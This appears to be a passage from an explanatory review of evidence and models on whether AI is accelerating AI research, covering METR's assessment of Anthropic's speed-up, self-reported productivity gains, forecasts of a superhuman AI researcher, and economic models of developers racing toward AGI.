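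Even if research passes the threshold, progress could soon slow down. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the software than others, and the parts it couldn't improve would then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new model architectures.

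Acceleration could also be narrow if Chalmers's correlation obstacle holds. AI might keep improving its own programming and algorithm design while its other skills lag, perhaps for lack of data. This feedback would then produce a superhuman AI researcher but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but they note that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn much more from each example, which would quickly improve all the other skills.

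### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR is right that the company's overall progress has roughly doubled in speed. She did not work on METR's investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. Each step of her calculation needs a further assumption.

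| What speeds up | By how much | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability progress | About 2 times | METR measured it correctly, and AI caused most of it |
| Algorithmic gains | 2–3 times | Progress comes from algorithms and training compute, and compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour, at the start | 4–9 times | Labour and experiment compute are equally important |
| Research labour, now | About 10 times | Each new gain takes more work than the last |

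The second row follows because algorithms are only one source of progress. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms originally contributed twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress would need to be only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

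For the third row, she assumes that research speed depends equally on labour and experiment compute, as in the middle row of the earlier table on elasticity. Doubling research speed with the same chips then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This assumption is the most fragile step. If labour had only 30% of the weight, as the Gemini researcher's guess suggests, doubling the speed would take about 10 times the labour and tripling it about 39 times. If labour and chips were strong complements, even unlimited labour might not be enough.

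If METR is right that AI roughly doubled the pace of progress, and if it did so mainly by adding labour, then labour and chips can't be very strong complements, at least over the range observed so far. This evidence is indirect but more recent than Whitfill and Wu's data, which end in 2024.

The final step is to account for ideas getting harder to find. Working faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to keep up its new pace. Its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra guesses the uplift is now about 10 times, but says it could be substantially more or less.

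How much the uplift has to grow depends heavily on *r*. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year, and a company has kept algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace for six months. With labour and chips equally important, the uplift would have to grow about fivefold over those six months if *r* is 1, and slightly more than double if *r* is 2. Cotra's increase to 10 is smaller than either, unless the uplift started near the bottom of her range. Her figure is therefore easier to accept if *r* is high or the acceleration has lasted only a few months.

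Cotra finds some support for her calculation in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say its internal models give them an uplift of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and her calculation could have produced a wide range of answers. She compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She says it isn't the same as giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

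If the staff's reports were accurate, going from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% requirement, provided it took no more than about seven ECI points. But the true requirement would be stricter, because a person's uplift on their own work is larger than the increase in total research effort, which also depends on chips.

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, points to superintelligence within a year, but her own assumptions give reasons to doubt it. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, *r* has to be above 2 for extra copies alone to keep progress accelerating at fixed compute. And because ideas are getting harder to find, some of each increase in uplift only offsets the added difficulty. The extrapolation is more plausible if AI researchers are also becoming more skilled or the company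 keeps adding chips, neither of which the basic model includes.

### Delays and other developers

The models so far assume that an improvement helps research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company has to test the idea, train a new model with it and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay and replaces *r* with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. If the number is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next generation, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In the basic model, where AI does all the research without delay, the reproduction number equals *r*.

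The length of each development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. Adding AI researchers or chips can speed up progress within a cycle, but a faster takeoff requires shorter cycles or a higher reproduction number. A reproduction number of 1.2 would add at most 20% per cycle, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress at first.

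Burtsev also assumes that research gets much harder as a given approach to AI nears its limits. This eventually pushes the number below 1 and ends the acceleration until someone finds a new approach. He set the model so that AGI would take 24 years with no feedback, then ran it with feedback of different strengths.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
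|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Reproduction number always below 1 | 21 | 53 |
| Slightly above 1 for a time | 13 | 12 |
| Well above 1 for a time | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Far above 1 for a time | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of AGI and superintelligence for illustration, so these are not forecasts. But they do show that feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than the time before AGI, because its effects build up. In the third row, the reproduction number falls below 1 well before AGI arrives, and the gap is still only a sixth of what it would have been. So a temporary acceleration could bring AGI and superintelligence much closer together, even if it ended before anyone built an AGI.

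Burtsev's most distinctive result is that several developers can sustain acceleration together even when none could alone. Companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from its rival's. Each company's own feedback would be too weak to sustain acceleration, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of his scenarios, three closely connected developers go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, though none has a number above 1 by itself. Three more secretive companies take 6.1 years, with 25% more research effort.

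A company therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion by measuring only its own progress, and *r* for the whole industry may be higher than a study of one company would suggest. Burtsev doesn't estimate how much developers learn from one another, and they may share less as their research becomes more valuable.

### The deciding parameter

In all of these models, acceleration sustains itself only when each improvement in AI leads to enough extra research to produce a larger improvement next time. Having AI do all the research is neither necessary for this nor guaranteed to cause it. None of the models supports Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They also suggest that any acceleration would eventually end, though perhaps only after AI had improved a great deal.

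In the basic model, the outcome depends only on *r*. If research also needs experiments, progress accelerates if *r* multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in efficiency is above 1. Estimates of *r* run from about 0.8 to 2.1, so *r* itself could be above or below 1. The second factor is less certain. If labour and chips are strong complements, it falls towards zero as AI labour grows, and no plausible *r* could keep the product above 1.

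More chips would relax this limit. Better AI brings in revenue, which developers can spend on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to acceleration or even produce it. If the software loop is too weak, AI could still go from AGI to superintelligence, but at a slower pace that depends largely on construction.

Developers could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish what share of their research budgets they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. The ideal experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both.

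## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Until autumn 2026, most of the public evidence on how much AI helps AI research came from AI companies' own surveys and technical documents. The most direct evidence now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its two main conclusions are that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main cause. Both are uncertain, and the second is harder to check.

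### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the report at length, the company gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of merged code and records of spending on AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of agreed topics and met frequently with two researchers who they believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

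In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

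Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

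Anthropic was also about to go public, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. This is a better reason to doubt the company's own statements than to doubt METR's estimate. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

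METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report showed that the company had been less candid with the public than with its reviewers. The public version, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

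### Measuring the pace

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both this version and Epoch's original use item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model can get a score even if it has been run on only some of the benchmarks, much as students who sat different exams can be compared if the exams had some questions in common.

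Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic technical document. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to index scores over time, one before and one after a chosen date, and compares their slopes. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR found a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

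| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main measurement, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's results under different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's result with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

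The 95% interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which shows how much the answer depends on the method. The bottom of that range would mean almost no acceleration. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 therefore reflects the overall uncertainty better than the 95% interval does.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could read the trend as unchanged apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but there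 are only a few of them and outsiders can't test them.

The 1.4 result could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or that it used to be slow and has since caught up. METR itself warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to normal growth would look like acceleration.

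### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Training compute had already been growing rapidly for years, so it would have had to grow even faster to speed up progress. METR had Anthropic's own training figures for many areas, so this is one of its better-supported conclusions. Compute could still have contributed a lot to progress without causing the acceleration.

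Other causes are possible, including better data, extra staff and an algorithmic idea that happened to work very well. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in pace rather than all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. The AI-driven acceleration would then be 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates, and AI's help would account for a little under two-fifths of Anthropic's current progress.

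METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports that view. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company reported that it had interviewed the people responsible for the model's advances and that they had received no significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence on the question, but also the hardest for it to substantiate publicly. If both accounts are right, AI's contribution must have gone from minor to dominant within about a year.

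Past accelerations are another reason for caution. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, an increase almost as large as the one METR found. The length of task that models can complete, which is METR's own measure, began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which Epoch AI again attributed to reasoning models. A new training method can evidently almost double the pace by itself, so the size of Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence of its cause.

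METR's case for AI as the cause therefore depends mainly on what it saw and heard inside the company. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Employees said the gain came mostly from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous work played a smaller role that might soon grow. But METR had no comparison showing how fast Anthropic would have moved without Claude. If a team found an excellent training method while using Claude more than ever, it might give Claude too much of the credit.

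METR also looked for bottlenecks, which matter to the dispute over whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the finding does little to settle the dispute for outsiders.

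### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees reported an average twelvefold uplift, an often-repeated figure that is much larger than any in METR's measurements. It comes from informal Slack polls in October of employees who used the company's most capable internal model. According to Infobae, METR considers it very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's work isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

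People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial in which METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

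That trial is weak evidence of how useful AI was by late 2026, because the tools have improved greatly since then. By February 2026, METR had newer data that pointed towards a speed-up. Fair trials had also become harder to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will understate its benefit. The 2025 result is still relevant to how far we can trust self-reports, because the programmers were wrong about even the direction of the effect on work they had just finished.

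The figures that people report have nevertheless risen steeply.

| When | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Respondents to a METR survey | 2 times the value of work |
| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic employees, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic employees | About 4 times |
| Some months before October 2026 | Anthropic employees, about Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
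| October 2026 | Anthropic employees, about an unreleased model | About 12 times |

These questions weren't identical. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its survey, and the median answer for speed was a threefold gain. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people may use AI for unimportant tasks, such as making charts or tidying code that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. It also asked the March 2026 question about March 2025, for which respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times, and about March 2027, for which they predicted 2.5 times. METR found their answers fairly consistent, but still saw reasons to doubt that the gains were that large.

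The 16 employees' estimates of the gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, according to Anthropic's technical document for the model. The average hardly matters when the answers vary that much. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

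A claim of fourfold productivity is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one where technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. An employee who finishes a piece of code in a quarter of the usual time may honestly report a fourfold gain without coming close to this standard.

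Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up one kind of work overstates the speedup in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research also depends on compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

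By the same reasoning, if all research labour had become 12 times as productive, and labour and experiment compute were equally important, algorithmic progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms account for 60 to 80% of progress, overall progress would be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is at the upper end of METR's range. Either the staff's twelvefold estimate is too high, or chips limit research more than this calculation assumes.

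Code output is easier to measure than research productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argued that this implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. If research always needs code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times the code means eight times the research. If code and other work are equally important and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times the research.

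Kwa's argument holds only if a line of code is as useful as before. If AI agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold and his figure of 2.8 falls to 2. People also tend to write more code for each idea they test when code is easier to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

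### What AI can do by itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to measure how much research their models do with limited help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so a change in how generously the models grade could look like a change in automation.

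Claude's 26% share of the tasks isn't enough to double the pace. If every task took equally long and Claude finished its share instantly without supervision, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the whole process would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from Claude helping people with the tasks they lead, which is what Anthropic's employees told METR.

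The remaining tasks are also probably harder to hand over. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Its August risk report included a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The newest model is clearly the best, but Mythos 5's lower score shows that general improvements don't always make a model a better researcher.

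OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged this by its own measurements, and that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns also need help, but it means that counting successful tasks exaggerates how much the system can do alone.

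Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI on whole research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

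Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Anthropic has also trained at least two more models since July. But the study is valuable because people with no stake in the models' success judged the research as a whole. Its result fits Anthropic's description of Claude as strong at carrying out experiments and weak at deciding what is worth doing. A company can do research much faster with such a model as long as its own researchers supply the judgement.

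### The case for doubt

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made one of the more detailed sceptical arguments in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, before METR's report. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues also found the feedback too weak, but by a factor of less than two, with central figures of a 9% gain against the 15% required.

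Naam relies partly on OpenAI data, which he reads as showing that its models' performance on real research tasks has stayed roughly flat while benchmark scores have risen. He also argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. That could explain why staff feel far more productive than the rate of progress would suggest.

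METR's report weakens his claim that there were no signs of acceleration, which he based on public evidence that didn't include the unreleased models. His argument about the strength of the feedback still holds, because a single increase in pace doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing. Suppose again that Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 could come from a jump to a steady 19 points a year, or from a pace that climbed gradually from 10 to 28 over the year. A steady pace would fit a one-time benefit from adopting a useful tool, while a rising pace would fit compounding feedback. A year of data and a few recent models aren't enough to tell reliably which happened.

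The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so scores could rise quickly while the ability to choose a research direction improves slowly. Lorica thinks it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complicated work, though he still considers the central finding important. But Infobae reports that METR might be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

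Revenue, which offers a check that doesn't depend on tests, doesn't yet confirm the acceleration in the index. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total would grow faster even if neither company's growth sped up.

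There is even less evidence from other companies. METR examined only Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's report on Argon found no significant acceleration. Google may be behind, or it may have measured something different. Until another developer gives outsiders similar access, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's experience is typical. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with the estimate of a doubling.

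On balance, the evidence suggests that AI research at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is an important cause. Independent researchers saw the internal data, and their main explanation fits what employees told them and the growth in merged code. The evidence is much weaker on whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3, and weaker again on whether the pace is still rising.

### How forecasts moved

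METR's report changed some forecasts more than that uncertainty might seem to justify. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project, which moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Everyone who wrote the update now shares that forecast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

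They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
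| Run the group's full model and keep only outcomes with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives a later date if the outcomes must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because that rules out many of the fastest-growing ones. The first method is the least demanding argument for 2027 because it requires only that the recent pace holds, without further acceleration.

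These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Some rely on METR's estimate, some on employees' reports of their own productivity, and one on Claude's ratings of Anthropic's tasks. If the reports from Anthropic's employees and Claude's ratings are both too high, several of the dates would move later.

When a measurement is almost impossible under a model, the measurement could also be wrong. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3 times, its lowest plausible figure. If AI caused 80% of that, the AI-driven part would be 1.24 times. That would make Ryan Greenblatt's forecast about right, since the Redwood researcher had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed, such as AI becoming better at coding than they had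 assumed, but reached no firm conclusion.

Many other forecasters expect much slower progress, though the available surveys all predate METR's report. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community estimate on 26 July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

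These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one. Someone could expect that researcher in 2027 and AGI in the 2030s if they thought AI would be slow to gain the remaining skills. A superhuman researcher in 2027 is harder to reconcile with AGI in 2050, since the researcher would have more than 20 years to work on the missing skills.

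The institute itself says the latest benchmark results suggest that the survey's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But AI may keep beating expectations on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure well while its other skills lag. Toby Ord, in a 2026 online discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over roughly the same period, so the next year of results should provide strong evidence against one of these views.

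## Why would a developer whose model speeds up its own research keep going?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that nobody slows development on purpose. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Their companies have since trained more capable models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why firms that would both prefer to slow down find it so hard. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain this by modelling development as a race, and most of their explanations don't assume that anyone is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

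### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

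A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6, team B has 0.5, both know this, and the enmity *e* is 1. If both take full precautions, A wins. But B can overtake A by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of its safety, A can respond by cutting its own, and so on. This stops only when A's safety has fallen to 0.1. B would then have to abandon every precaution to catch up, which would make a disaster certain, so B has nothing to gain. A wins with a 90% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

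The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with the maximum capability set at 1. At that setting, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
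| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes winning more valuable. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and a team's precautions matter only if that team wins. Knowledge raises it because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

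Armstrong and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary that more information increases the danger. When enmity is 0.5, the risk is lower if every team knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

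These percentages depend on invented payoffs, so they aren't estimates of the real danger. The teams also choose their precautions only once, and none can decline to build the AI. The model is a better explanation of why a developer in a race would cut corners on safety than of why it would stay in the race.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the question of whether developers would stop. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race to AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it.

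### Racing at an expected loss

A simple example shows how a developer could rationally keep going. Developer A is slightly ahead of developer B and has to decide whether to continue. If A continues, it reaches the decisive AI first. A then loses *L* if there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p*, and gains *W* otherwise. If A stops and B continues, B gets there first. The probability of catastrophe is then *p*′, and A still loses *L* if it happens but otherwise gains *S*, the value of second place.

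Continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL*

Being overtaken is worth (1 − *p*′)*S* − *p*′*L*

The advantage of continuing is therefore (1 − *p*)*W* − (1 − *p*′)*S* + (*p*′ − *p*)*L*. If *W* is larger than *S* and B is at least as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, the last term can't be negative. The first term is also larger than the second, unless catastrophe is certain either way, so continuing is better for A however large *L* is.

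For example, suppose both risks are 10%, *W* = 10, *S* = 2 and *L* = 100. Continuing is worth 9 − 10 = −1 to A, and being overtaken is worth 1.8 − 10 = −8.2. A expects a loss either way, but a larger one if it stops alone. If *L* were 1,000, the two values would be −91 and −98.2, and A would still prefer to continue by 7.2.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same cancellation in a model where two players decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 1, the loser gets none of the prize, AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Each player will deploy once AGI is worth about 1.1, because deploying then beats letting the other go first. But neither can expect a gain unless AGI is worth at least 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe costs 200, the region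 grows, because the upper value rises to 23.3 while the lower one stays the same.

Both calculations assume that the rival will continue whatever the developer does. Suppose instead that B might stop if A does, and that a joint halt is worth 5 to A. If B follows with probability *q*, stopping is worth 5*q* − 8.2(1 − *q*) to A. This exceeds −1 only if *q* is above 7.2 ÷ 13.2, so A should stop if it thinks B is more than about 55% likely to follow.

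The size of the catastrophe matters again once a joint halt is possible. With *L* at 1,000, A should stop if B has even a 7% chance of following. Tan responds to a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable when the danger is large enough, by saying that it describes a race that hasn't begun. He treats the opponent's acceleration as a given once a race is under way. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since a developer can stop in the middle of a race and its rival can see that it has. His result does describe well a developer that has given up on its rival ever stopping.

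The example also shows that the kind of race depends on the risk. If the shared risk were below about 4.5%, continuing would be worth more than 5, and A would continue even if B were certain to stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. At higher risks, A wants to stop if B will and to continue if B won't. Fudenberg and Koh find the same division in a more general model and call the high-risk case a problem of coordination rather than competition. An online essay's title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects the more pessimistic label. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers fit the coordination case.

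Firms can still fail to coordinate if they don't trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes, depending on which they expect. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

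A's decision also depends on how much it loses by coming second. If *S* were 8 instead of 2, A would need only a 23% chance that B would follow. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, because AGI would give the winner lasting dominance. Several frontier developers have so far sold similar models side by side, so this assumption requires AGI to be very different from the products that led up to it.

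### Who is the safer developer?

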